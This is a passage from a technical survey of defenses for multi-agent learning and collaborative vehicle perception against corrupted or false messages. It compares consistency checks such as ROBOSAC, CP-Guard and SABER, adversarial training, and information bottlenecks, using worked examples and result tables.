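The margins of error are wide, up to 39 points for CroMAC under the stronger Hallway attack. The ensemble's guarantee also does not apply in this comparison. The attack can alter all the messages, and with three agents each receiver gets only two, so the requirement $C < (N-1)/2$ allows no false messages. A test with one completely false message in a larger team would probably favor the ensemble.

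The ensemble's 98% on Hallway is also far above the few percent that Song and colleagues measured on their versions of the task. Subset size may explain much of the difference, since a subset of two includes every message when there are only two incoming messages.

### Newer certificates

Certifying the return directly avoids adding up separate guarantees for each step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does this for a single smoothed agent whose observation can change by a bounded amount at every step. It bounds a risk-averse measure of the return, one that gives bad episodes extra weight.

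Neither subset voting nor CroMAC covers an attack that combines one completely false message with small changes to the others. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies predictions against a similar mix of a limited number of discrete changes and a bounded continuous shift. It certifies one prediction at a time, so a team would still need a way to extend the guarantee over an episode. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to teams of language models.

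The sender can also supply some of the evidence. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards and recommend good ones to each other. Each recommendation comes with a confidence interval computed only from verified rewards, and receivers keep the recommendations whose intervals are narrow and have high lower ends. Corrupted feedback can lead an agent to recommend a bad option, but it doesn't make the interval wrong. A hijacked sender could presumably invent an interval, unless receivers can check the rewards behind it.

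*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distills a team's networks into decision trees and checks safety properties on a probabilistic model built from the trees. The trees reach 97.9% fidelity to the networks, and the safety results held in simulation to within 0.6 percentage points. But the guarantee applies only to the model, and the paper doesn't claim that its bounds are always conservative.

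The table compares the main certificates. Run-time cost is the number of times the network must run. The figures for subset voting assume ten agents and pairs of messages.

| Method | What the attacker may change | What it guarantees | Probability | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset vote, discrete actions | Up to $C$ messages, in any way | Return no lower than the ablation policy's worst clean episode | Certain if the vote check passes at every step | 36 per decision |
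| Subset median, continuous actions | Up to $C$ messages, in any way | Return no lower than the clean average minus the loss term | Certain if most subsets are clean | 36 per decision |
| Median over $D$ sampled subsets | Up to $C$ messages, in any way | Action within the benign range | $p_D$ per step, falling with episode length | $D$ per decision |
| Randomized ablation | A limited number of pixels, in any way | Same label | 95% per image | 11,000 per certified image |
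| Policy smoothing | Every agent's observation, slightly | Same actions, and a lower bound on the return from a tree search | 99% per test before correction, lower for a whole episode | 10,000 per state, times the states searched |
| CroMAC | Every message, slightly | Intervals for estimated action values, proved only from $z$ onward | Certain for changes to $z$, unproved for messages | 1 per decision, or about 2 with the intervals |

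## Sampling for consensus in multi-vehicle perception

Subset voting fails once false messages outnumber honest ones, because the receiver has nothing else to check them against. A car can usually also use its own sensors, which cover part of the scene its neighbors describe. It can try different groups of neighbors and keep one whose data fits its own observations. In principle, this works even if most of the neighbors send false messages.

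### How vehicles share what they perceive

In *collaborative perception*, vehicles pool sensor data so that each can detect objects it can't see alone. They could send raw lidar scans or finished lists of objects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, note that raw scans take a lot of bandwidth and that object lists discard detail. Many systems therefore send intermediate features, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from scan to list:

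1. Each vehicle's encoder turns its scan into a *feature map*, a grid seen from above with a vector of numbers in each cell.
2. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates every map it receives to line up with its own.
3. It fuses the maps, for instance by averaging them cell by cell.
4. A decoder turns the fused map into boxes around the detected objects.

The decoder receives only the fused map, so one altered feature map can add or erase objects, even if it carries a valid signature. All the vehicles usually run the same network, so an attacker who controls one car can use its copy to work out harmful changes. These changes have to survive fusion and decoding, so making them takes more skill than adding a false box to an object list, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls trivial.

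*Average precision* scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it finds real objects without reporting ones that aren't there. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated test in which a car scored 81.3 with five honest teammates and 63.5 with only its own lidar. When one of the five teammates was an attacker and the car had no defense, its score fell to 39.7, much lower than when it worked alone.

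A car can compare the fused result with its own detections, because running the decoder on its own feature map produces a list of boxes in the same form. Many agents lack such a reference. For example, a drone that has seen no sign of the hiker has no answer of its own to compare with its teammates' reports.

### ROBOSAC

Li and colleagues' defense, ROBOSAC, adapts RANSAC, a classic method for fitting a model to data with outliers by trying small random samples. At each frame, the ego vehicle does the following:

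1. It detects objects from its own feature map alone.
2. It picks $s$ teammates at random, fuses their maps with its own, and detects objects again.
3. It compares the two sets of boxes.
4. If they agree well enough, it uses the fused result. Otherwise it returns to step 2 and draws another subset.
5. If $N$ draws all fail, it uses its own detections.

The agreement score is the Jaccard similarity,

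$$J = \frac{M}{A + B - M},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of boxes in the two results and $M$ is the number that match. Suppose the car alone finds 10 objects. If an honest subset confirms them and adds 4 more, $J = 10/14 = 0.71$. If a harmful map erases 7 of the 10 and adds 20 false ones, $J = 3/30 = 0.10$. With a threshold of 0.3, the value Li and colleagues used, the car accepts the first result and rejects the second.

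ROBOSAC needs only one subset without corrupted messages, whereas Sun and colleagues' median needs most subsets to be free of them. When four of five teammates were attackers, ROBOSAC found the honest one after an average of 4.7 draws.

### How many draws it takes

If a share $\eta$ of the teammates are attackers, ROBOSAC takes the chance that a subset of $s$ is clean to be $(1-\eta)^s$. To find at least one clean subset with probability $p$, it then needs

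$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil$$

draws. With one attacker among five teammates, subsets of three and $p = 0.99$, the chance per draw is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the formula gives $N = 7$.

Seven draws are too few because the formula treats the three picks as independent, as if the car could pick the same teammate twice. Only $\binom{4}{3} = 4$ of the $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ possible subsets leave out the attacker, so each draw has a 0.4 chance of avoiding it. The probability that at least one of seven draws does so is $1 - 0.6^7$, or 97.2%. Nine draws just miss 99%, so the car needs ten.

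Li and colleagues measured success rates close to those predicted by exact counting. With one attacker and subsets of four, the formula gives nine draws for a 99% chance of success. The car found a clean subset within nine draws in 89% of frames, and exact counting predicts 87%. With two attackers and subsets of three, it succeeded within the allotted 19 draws in 86% of frames, as exact counting predicts.

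The car could avoid most of this overhead by never repeating a subset. In the worked example, six draws would then succeed 99.5% of the time, and seven would always succeed, because only six subsets contain the attacker.

Each draw takes another pass through the network. On the graphics card used in the test, the car's own detection took 17 milliseconds and each fused detection took 27. That leaves time for six draws at five frames per second, or three at ten frames per second, the rate in the widely used OPV2V dataset. The table shows what is lost by allowing fewer draws, with one attacker and subsets of three.

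| Draws allowed | Clean subset found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 69.8 |
| 3 | 77% | 74.8 |
| 5 | 96% | 76.6 |
| 7 | 100% | 77.3 |

Even a single draw scores higher than the 63.5 a car gets on its own, because the car just uses its own detections if the draw fails. A car that stays with the same teammates can also record which ones passed and skip the search in later frames.

ROBOSAC needs the share of attackers to choose $s$. If that share is unknown, it first tries all five teammates, then subsets of four, three, two and one, and spreads the attempts over several frames. This takes one draw if there are no attackers, and it took 77 draws when all five teammates were attackers.

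### CP-Guard and group testing

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require knowing what share of teammates are attackers. It uses group testing, a method laboratories use to screen pooled blood samples. The ego vehicle splits its teammates into two random groups and fuses each group's maps with its own. If a group's result agrees with the ego vehicle's own view, the vehicle accepts everyone in that group. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and repeats the test until it has isolated every attacker or found enough honest teammates.

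With one attacker among five, the first split gives groups of two and three. Isolating the attacker takes either four or six checks, with an average of 4.8. The table compares the average number of checks needed to find all the honest teammates, with the maximum in brackets.

| Attackers among five | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | One by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (19) | 4.8 (6) | 5 |
| 2 | 10.4 (39) | 6.6 (8) | 5 |
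| 3 | 8.3 (46) | 7.6 (8) | 5 |
| 4 | 4.7 (17) | 8.0 (8) | 5 |

CP-Guard is far more predictable than ROBOSAC, which can need dozens of draws in an unlucky run. The paper's comparison leaves out checking each teammate in turn, which takes five checks in a team this small and needs fewer checks than group testing whenever there are two or more attackers. Group testing is more efficient in large teams with few attackers. Finding one attacker among 100 teammates takes 12 to 14 checks instead of 100.

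CP-Guard was built for *segmentation*, in which the network labels every cell of the map as road, vehicle, building and so on. It measures agreement with

$$L = \frac{\sum_j w_j \sum_i p^0_{ij}\, p^{\text{fuse}}_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j \left(\sum_i p^0_{ij} + \sum_i p^{\text{fuse}}_{ij}\right)},$$

where $p^0_{ij}$ and $p^{\text{fuse}}_{ij}$ are the probabilities that the ego and fused maps give to class $j$ in cell $i$, and $w_j$ gives rare classes more weight. The paper calls this the *collaborative consistency loss*, but it is really a similarity, and a low value is the suspicious one. The paper also says it approaches 1 when the maps agree. As printed, it can't exceed 0.5, because two identical maps of zeros and ones give a denominator twice the numerator.

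The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.02, the car accepted the attacker as a teammate and its segmentation score dropped to 26.0. At 0.08, it scored 39.3. At 0.15, it rejected so many honest teammates that it scored 37.5, barely above the 37.1 it would have scored alone. The best threshold was chosen using the same attack that the paper reports results on, so a car facing an unfamiliar attack would probably do somewhat worse.

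### CP-uniGuard's adaptive threshold

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, extend the method to object detection and let the threshold adjust itself. The car keeps two lists of recent agreement scores, one for groups it judged honest and one for groups it judged contaminated. At each frame it computes

$$\tilde\varepsilon_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q^{\text{honest}}_{1-\alpha} + q^{\text{contaminated}}_{\beta}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_t = (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \eta\,\tilde\varepsilon_t .$$

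Here $q_x$ is the score below which a share $x$ of the list falls, and $\eta$ now sets how fast the threshold moves. The car accepts a group if its score is at least $\varepsilon_t$. In the tests, the threshold settled near 0.4 for a range of starting values.

The paper claims to prove that this rule wrongly rejects at most a share $\alpha$ of honest groups and misses at most a share $\beta$ of contaminated ones, but the proof mistakenly treats the score that 95% of honest groups fall below as if only 5% fell below it. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and contaminated ones between 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the rule instead sets the threshold at $(0.88 + 0.31)/2 = 0.595$, which rejects 24% of honest groups rather than at most 5%. Using the 5th percentile of honest scores and the 95th percentile of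 contaminated scores would fix this example.

The lists also depend on the car's own verdicts, so it files any attack it misses as honest.

### How much of the benefit survives

The next table covers two standard ways of computing a harmful change to a feature map, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). Detection scores are average precision, and segmentation scores are the average overlap between predicted and true areas. The last column is the gain with the defense on divided by the gain when every teammate is honest, with both gains measured over the ego view.

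| Defense and task | Attack | Ego view only | All honest | No defense | With defense | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, detection | PGD | 64.1 | 81.8 | 44.2 | 77.9 | 78% |
| ROBOSAC, detection | C&W | 64.1 | 81.8 | – | 74.5 | 59% |
| CP-uniGuard, detection | PGD | 64.1 | 81.8 | 44.2 | 80.4 | 92% |
| CP-uniGuard, detection | C&W | 64.1 | 81.8 | – | 80.2 | 91% |
| CP-Guard, segmentation | PGD | 37.1 | 40.5 | 14.3 | 39.3 | 67% |
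| CP-Guard, segmentation | C&W | 37.1 | 40.5 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 26% |

The comparison that puts CP-uniGuard ahead of ROBOSAC may not be fair. ROBOSAC stopped at three teammates, even though four were honest, and three honest teammates can reach a score of only about 78. The ROBOSAC scores in the CP-uniGuard paper are also identical to those Li and colleagues published two years earlier, when the attacker could change each map by up to 0.5. The attacker CP-uniGuard faced could change each map by only 0.1.

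On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, CP-uniGuard scored 58.3 under attack, compared with 42.2 for ROBOSAC and 36.6 for no defense. The score without an attack was 59.4. The paper doesn't report a score for the ego view alone on this dataset, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of sharing CP-uniGuard preserved.

Two attackers are harder to handle than one. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five vehicles, two of them compromised. With one common fusion method, the ego view alone scored 56.4 and full honest collaboration scored 80.7. ROBOSAC averaged 64.1 and CP-Guard's group testing averaged 68.4, so they kept 32% and 49% of the gain from full honest collaboration. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the two compromised vehicles contributed no honest information.

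### When honest teammates disagree with the ego view

All of these methods treat disagreement with the ego vehicle's view as a sign of attack. But other cars can see things the ego vehicle can't, which is the main reason to use their messages. When they do, a result based on uncorrupted messages also disagrees with the ego vehicle's view.

Suppose a car waits at a junction behind a truck and sees only two objects. Honest teammates reveal six more, including a car approaching from the left. The agreement is $2/8 = 0.25$, below ROBOSAC's threshold of 0.3. The waiting car therefore rejects any such subset of honest teammates and falls back on its own view, which omits the approaching car.

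Now suppose the car sees ten objects and one approaching car is hidden from it. The honest fused result has eleven boxes, so $J = 10/11 \approx 0.91$. If an attacker erases the hidden car, the fused result matches the ego view exactly and $J = 1$. Because the false result scores higher, no threshold can accept the true result and reject the false one.

It is hard to tell from the published scores how often either case occurs in traffic. ROBOSAC's scores come from one simulated 100-frame scene at an intersection, and they are averages that weight a parked car in plain view the same as a hidden car about to cross. The CP-uniGuard paper acknowledges that attackers who agree on a false object in the ego vehicle's blind spot may go undetected, and that a fault in the ego vehicle's own sensors could make honest teammates look malicious.

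Newer defenses that analyze individual objects in more detail also penalize honest cars. In Liu and colleagues' tests on scenes with no attack, MATE, which keeps a running trust score for each car, penalized a given honest car in 13% to 28% of cases. Another defense, MADE, did so in about 10%. Losing one honest car from every frame lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector.

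An attacker can exploit this without sending any messages. Liu and colleagues placed specially shaped objects in the scene that some cars could detect and others couldn't, and MATE then penalized the targeted honest car in up to 88% of scenarios. As a partial remedy, they had each car mark regions where its own perception was doubtful and excluded those regions from the trust score. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%.

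ROBOSAC rarely made this mistake because a disagreement about one object hardly changes the agreement over a whole scene. This insensitivity is a problem when a deliberately false message causes the disagreement.

### Lies about a single object

Li and colleagues assumed that an attack would change the detections drastically. They warned that future attackers might find subtler changes, though they knew of none at the time. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*. ROBOSAC and CP-Guard stopped every crude attack, but when attacks added or removed one object, ROBOSAC stopped only 12% to 15% of them and CP-Guard 17% to 21%.

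Without a defense, the crude attack lowered average precision by 62.7 points, while the single-object attacks lowered it by 1.8 to 4.2 points. A defense can therefore restore average precision almost completely and still miss a single false object that causes a crash.

Comparing more detailed data helps, but less so once the attacker adapts. CAD, a defense in which cars also exchange maps of occupied and empty space, stopped 83.5% of the fake objects from an earlier attack. It stopped only 32.0% of those from Tao and colleagues' attacker, which took the defense into account when choosing where and when to act.

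A car can also hide a lie about one object behind accurate reports about others. If it reports on 20 objects and lies about one, 95% of its reports are accurate, however long it is watched. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SABER, which keeps a separate record for each suspicious pairing of a car and an object. In the example, every report in the car's record for the object it lies about would be false.

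SABER relies on two differences between lies and honest mistakes. Most of the honest errors in their data concerned objects more than 50 metres away, and most were brief, whereas an attacker has to keep up a lie near the car to affect its driving. For each car and nearby object, SABER keeps a running total $S$ of how persistent the conflict is:

$$S \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ S + \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right) \text{ after a conflict}, \qquad S \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ S + \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right) \text{ otherwise}.$$

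Here $p_0$ is the usual rate of conflicts among honest cars and $p_1$ is a higher, suspicious rate. If $p_0 = 0.1$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, each conflict adds 1.61 to the total and each frame without one subtracts 0.59. Three conflict-free frames are therefore enough to cancel one conflict, while three conflicts in a row raise the total from zero to 4.83. Once the total passes a set limit, SABER compares the car's reports on that object with those of other cars, and it caps the car's overall trust at its lowest score on any object under review.

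SABER's detection rate for fabricated-object attacks was up to 96.4 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's, and it raised fewer false alarms. Its tests assume a single attacker. Its comparison also needs another car that can see the same place. SABER weights the evidence in proportion to $|2q - 1|$, where $q$ is the other cars' estimate of the probability that the object exists. When no other car can see the place, $q$ stays at 0.5 and the weight is zero. This protects an honest car that is the only one to see a hazard, but it also means the check does not penalize a car that invents a hazard there.

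When there are several attackers, the messages used to check a suspect vehicle may be corrupted too. GLST, a defense by He et al. that combines three kinds of check, kept an average precision of 69 with four attackers, using a looser standard for a correct box. Each attacker in the test worked out its changes independently, so the result doesn't cover attackers that coordinate their false messages.

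### The previous frame as a reference

A car can also compare the fused result with the one it accepted a moment ago. In Yu and colleagues' tests, results from successive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one. The previous result includes objects that only teammates could see, so the comparison doesn't penalize the car for keeping them. It also doesn't require the ego vehicle's own sensors to be reliable.

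Yu and colleagues split all the vehicles into two groups at each frame, check each group against the previous result, and use the record of passes and failures to work out how many attackers there are and which vehicles they are. The method averages 2.0 to 2.9 checks per frame. With five vehicles, it identified every attacker within about two to four frames, though with two attackers it also misjudged 6% of honest vehicles. Identification takes much longer in larger teams, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20.

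The method assumes that the first frame is correct. It also compares whole scenes, so a single false object would barely lower the similarity. Once the car accepts that object, the object becomes part of the reference for the next frame, and a later result that correctly leaves it out would have a slightly lower similarity.

### Position errors and delays

To fuse a sender's feature map with its own, the ego vehicle needs the sender's position and heading at the time of capture. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists false position data, false features and false object lists as ways to attack shared perception. Unintentional errors can have a similar effect. If the sender's heading is off by 1 degree, an object 50 metres from the sender appears 87 centimetres out of place, about half the width of a car. If the sender's data is a tenth of a second old, a car travelling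 at 30 m/s has since moved 3 metres.

If a 4.5-metre car appears 3 metres too far forward, the true and reported boxes share 1.5 metres of a combined 7.5, an overlap of 20%. A check that requires 50% overlap counts them as two objects, so an honest teammate's accurate observation of one car becomes two disagreements. Accepting looser matches would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker move a real car by 3 metres without failing the check. ROBOSAC's experiments don't vary position error or delay, so they don't show how many honest teammates it would reject on a real road.

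## Training message encoders and receivers for robustness

The consistency checks run while a car is driving and don't change its networks. A designer can also train the senders' encoders and the receivers' policies beforehand to cope with corrupted messages. This usually adds no computation at decision time, which suits a car that has time for only a few network passes per frame. But a team learns to withstand the attacks it met in training, so its designer has to guess which ones it will meet later.

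### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

In *adversarial training*, an attacker corrupts messages while the agents are learning. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the team's networks, $\phi$ an attacker, and $\Phi$ the set of attackers the designer allows for. The aim is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big], \qquad a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_i, \phi(m_i^{in})).$$

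R-MACRL pursues a similar worst case, but it trains a filter in front of the agents. Here the agents themselves learn.

Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly, since that would mean finding the best of all possible attackers. In practice the two sides take turns:

1. Train the team without attacks.
2. Freeze the team and train an attacker whose reward is the negative of the team's.
3. Freeze the attacker and go on training the team while the attacker alters its messages.
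4. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The third step can use standard training methods, because a team that faces a fixed attacker is equivalent to a team in an environment with different dynamics. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence for attacks on observations and actions in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

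Sun and colleagues used this scheme as the adversarial-training baseline for their subset vote. In FoodCollector they trained for 10,000 episodes, followed by five more rounds of 1,000 episodes for each side. They also shuffled the incoming messages, because a receiver that received false reports only from drone 4 could otherwise learn to ignore drone 4 and remain vulnerable if the attacker took over drone 2. Shuffling let them train against one fixed set of hijacked agents instead of every combination. The training still failed against an attacker who could send any message the format allowed.

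### Small changes to shared features

Adversarial training has done much better where the attacker can make only small changes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied cars that share feature maps, with an attacker who can shift each number in its own map by at most 0.1. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.1}\ \mathcal{L}\big(G(F(x_1), \dots, F(x_i) + \delta, \dots, F(x_N)),\, y\big).$$

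$F$ is the encoder that turns car $j$'s lidar scan $x_j$ into a map, $G$ fuses the maps and detects objects, $y$ is the list of true boxes, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the detection error. The minimum and maximum are swapped because the team now wants a low error rather than a high return. Each training example gets its own $\delta$.

The table gives average precision for teams of four cars. When there were several attackers, they planned their changes together.

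| Attackers in training | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| One | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| Two | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Three | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect on detection, so the harm came from how the attacker chose the changes. Training removed nearly all of the harm, even when every teammate was an attacker, which no voting defense could do. This is probably because a map with small changes still contains most of the honest information, and the network learned to ignore the changes. For comparison, two honest cars scored 82.2, so a car with three attacking teammates was probably still getting some useful information from them.

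Training against one attacker gave weaker protection against three, while training against three barely reduced performance when there were fewer. When the number of attackers is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate it.

These results come from a rather weak attacker, which took one optimization step per frame, starting from the changes it had made in the previous frame. Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial training requires knowing the threat model. Replacing an average inside the fusion network with a median does not require that knowledge, and it raised the score under one attacker from 52.3 to 67.7.

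Separately trained encoders use different codes, which gives a little protection. With two cars, an attack designed on a separately trained copy of the network lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3. An attacker who listened in on real messages and trained its copy to produce similar ones lowered the score to 72.5, and an attacker with the victim's actual network lowered it to 7.6.

### Why one attacker is not enough

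An attacker trained by trial and error tends to settle on one way of doing damage, so the team learns to handle that attack and may learn little about others. In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead train the team against a varied population of attackers, a method they call MA3C.

If five drones each send eight-number messages to the other four, an attacker that can alter every message differently has to choose $5 \times 4 \times 8 = 160$ numbers at each step, which is hard to learn. MA3C therefore splits each attacker into five virtual agents, one per sender. Each agent sees what its sender sees and chooses 32 numbers to add to that sender's outgoing messages. The agents learn together, and their reward is the negative of the drones' reward.

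The population holds 20 attackers. To keep them different, MA3C records how the drones behave under each attack and has a network compress those recordings into a short description. Two attackers count as similar if they make the team behave similarly. An update works like this:

1. Pick a quarter of the attackers at random and train each a little further, which produces new attackers.
2. Find the existing attacker closest to each new one.
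3. If even that one is far away, keep the new attacker and drop the oldest in the population.
4. Otherwise keep whichever of the two does more damage.

Between updates the team trains on episodes that each use one attacker drawn at random.

The next table gives success rates in percent against learned attackers that the teams had not trained with. In Gold Panner, one of three agents can see some gold and has to bring the others to it. On the StarCraft map, an Overseer must locate the enemy for two teammates.

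| Attacks during training | Hallway, two corridors | Hallway, three corridors | StarCraft | Gold Panner, four regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 26 | 38 |
| Random noise | 61 | 13 | 51 | 41 |
| One attacker and its earlier versions | 63 | 88 | 28 | 81 |
| Population, no diversity rule | 57 | 96 | 54 | 68 |
| MA3C | 91 | 98 | 67 | 81 |

On the StarCraft map, training against one attacker was hardly better than training against none. The attackers there had found several distinct tricks. One sent the Overseer's teammates to a false enemy position, another made units hold their fire, and a third left one unit wandering while its teammate fought alone. In Gold Panner the single attacker did just as well as the population, perhaps because the one thing worth attacking is the report of where the gold is. (The results for two corridors vary a lot between training runs, with standard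 deviations of around 40 points for the three middle methods.)

The population also takes far longer to train. On this version of Gold Panner, MA3C took about 123 hours, compared with 30 for the single attacker and 9 for a team that trained without attacks. A smaller population might be enough, since five attackers worked about as well as 20 on this task.

MA3C doesn't quite solve the min–max problem. It maximizes the average return over the population $\mathcal{P}$,

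$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{\phi \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi \mid \phi),$$

where $J(\pi \mid \phi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\phi$. A team that earns 90 against 19 attackers and 0 against the last one averages 85.5, so this objective prefers it to a team that earns 85 against all of them. The test scores are averages too, over 20 attackers that include some from the earliest stage of their training. They say little about the worst case.

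MA3C also beat subset voting when the attack affected only some of the channels, by 81% to 60% on the StarCraft map. But the team had only three agents, too few for subset voting's guarantee to hold, as in the comparison with CroMAC.

The attackers could change messages only within a limit. On most tasks, this limit applied to the sum of the absolute changes to a message, and it was 10 on the StarCraft map. Every method performed worse in tests with limits of up to 80, but MA3C still performed best. Yuan and colleagues rule out unlimited changes because, they argue, an effective defense may then be impossible. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea of an evolving population to attacks on the agents' actions.

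### Penalizing sensitivity to small changes

A *smoothness penalty* gets a similar effect without an attacker that plays whole episodes. It adds a term to the training loss that grows when a slight change to a message changes the receiver's behavior:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau, m)\,\big\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau, m+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

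Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A method that learns action values can penalize the squared change in those values instead. CroMAC similarly penalizes overlapping value intervals.

Suppose a message $m$ gives the hiker's position in kilometres east of the receiver, and the receiver flies east with probability $1/(1+e^{-10m})$ and west otherwise. If $m = 0.2$, it flies east 88% of the time. Lowering $m$ to $0.1$ reduces that to 73%, and the divergence between the two action distributions is 0.067. If the 10 in the formula is halved to 5, the probabilities become 73% and 62%, and the divergence falls to 0.026.

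The receiver is now steadier but less decisive. It flies the right way 73% of the time on an uncorrupted message, down from 88%. The penalty applies to any change in behavior, including changes that don't reduce the team's reward, whereas adversarial training responds only to lost reward.

If the attacker replaces the message with $-8$, the smoother receiver flies west with near certainty, as the original would have. Its score for flying east moves by 5 for each kilometre of error, so a change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.5 and a change of 8.2 moves it by 41. The penalty limits the slope of the response near honest messages, but the replacement message is far from them.

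Lee and colleagues list penalties like this among the common approaches to robust multi-agent learning. Yuan and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the single-agent versions, which they say have theoretical guarantees but limited robustness. The example fits that description, since its guarantee holds only within a small region.

### Limiting what a message can carry

Another approach is to limit the information that corruption can affect. An *information bottleneck* does this by training a network to keep only the part of its input that matters for a given target. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that the graph version extends this to agents whose information depends on their neighbors' information.

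Ding, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, built such a system, called MAGI. It minimizes

$$-I(Y; M) + \beta\, I(D; M).$$

$D$ consists of the agents' features and the network of links between the agents, $M$ is the message representation a receiver forms by combining its neighbors' features, and $Y$ is the chosen action. $I$ is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards messages that help choose the action, and the second penalizes all the information they contain.

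Suppose a drone's camera can show eight equally likely scenes, four of which mean "fly east" and four "fly west". A message that identifies the scene carries 3 bits, but only 1 is relevant to the action. Lower scores are better, so with $\beta = 0.1$, a message that gives only the direction, which scores $-0.9$, beats the full description, which scores $-1 + 0.3 = -0.7$. Silence scores 0. If $\beta$ is above 1, silence has the best score, so too strong a bottleneck stops communication.

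MAGI can't compute these quantities exactly, so it trains on bounds for them and adds the result to the usual loss with a weight of 0.1. One part of the bound penalizes a receiver for concentrating on a few of its neighbors, so some of MAGI's robustness may come from spreading attention across neighbors rather than from compression itself.

In tests on five StarCraft maps, MAGI faced an attack that combined random noise in the agents' features with changes to the links chosen to do harm. It won between 58% and 93% of its games, compared with 43% to 71% without the bottleneck, an average gain of about 20 percentage points. In another test on one of these maps, the changes to both features and links were chosen to do harm, and MAGI won 67% of games, compared with 39% for TarMAC.

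A bottleneck helps against noise because noise mostly damages detail, which the bottleneck discards. It doesn't block deliberate lies, because a lie can be as short as the truth. For example, "fly west" and "fly east" each take one bit, so any channel that can carry one can carry the other.

Compression can work against other defenses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Event-Triggered Integrated Communication and Control with Graph Information Bottleneck Optimization*, object that MAGI's agents must hear from everyone in range before they can judge what is important. In their version, an agent transmits only when it has something important enough to add. This saves bandwidth, but presumably also leaves a receiver with fewer overlapping reports to compare, and medians and votes depend on that overlap.

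### Spreading communication over more channels

Some teams are fragile because they depend on a few links. Ma and colleagues, who measured how unevenly T2MAC uses its channels, designed a method called DMAC to correct this. It starts from a team that has already learned to communicate:

1. An adversary learns to identify the channels that matter most at each moment, and masks them so that their messages don't get through.
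2. The team trains again on the episodes this produces. Since its favorite channels keep failing, it has to find other ways to pass the information.

The adversary adapts its choice of targets to the situation, because a link that is vital at one step may be idle at the next. Standen and colleagues' attack also adapts its targets, using gradients to find the messages, agents and timesteps where a victim is most susceptible.

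Under attack in StarCraft, a team with no defense won 27.8% of its games. Message reconstruction raised this to 33.2%, subset voting to 37.6%, and DMAC to 60.4%. Unlike the other two defenses, which act on messages as they arrive, DMAC can change how the team communicates.

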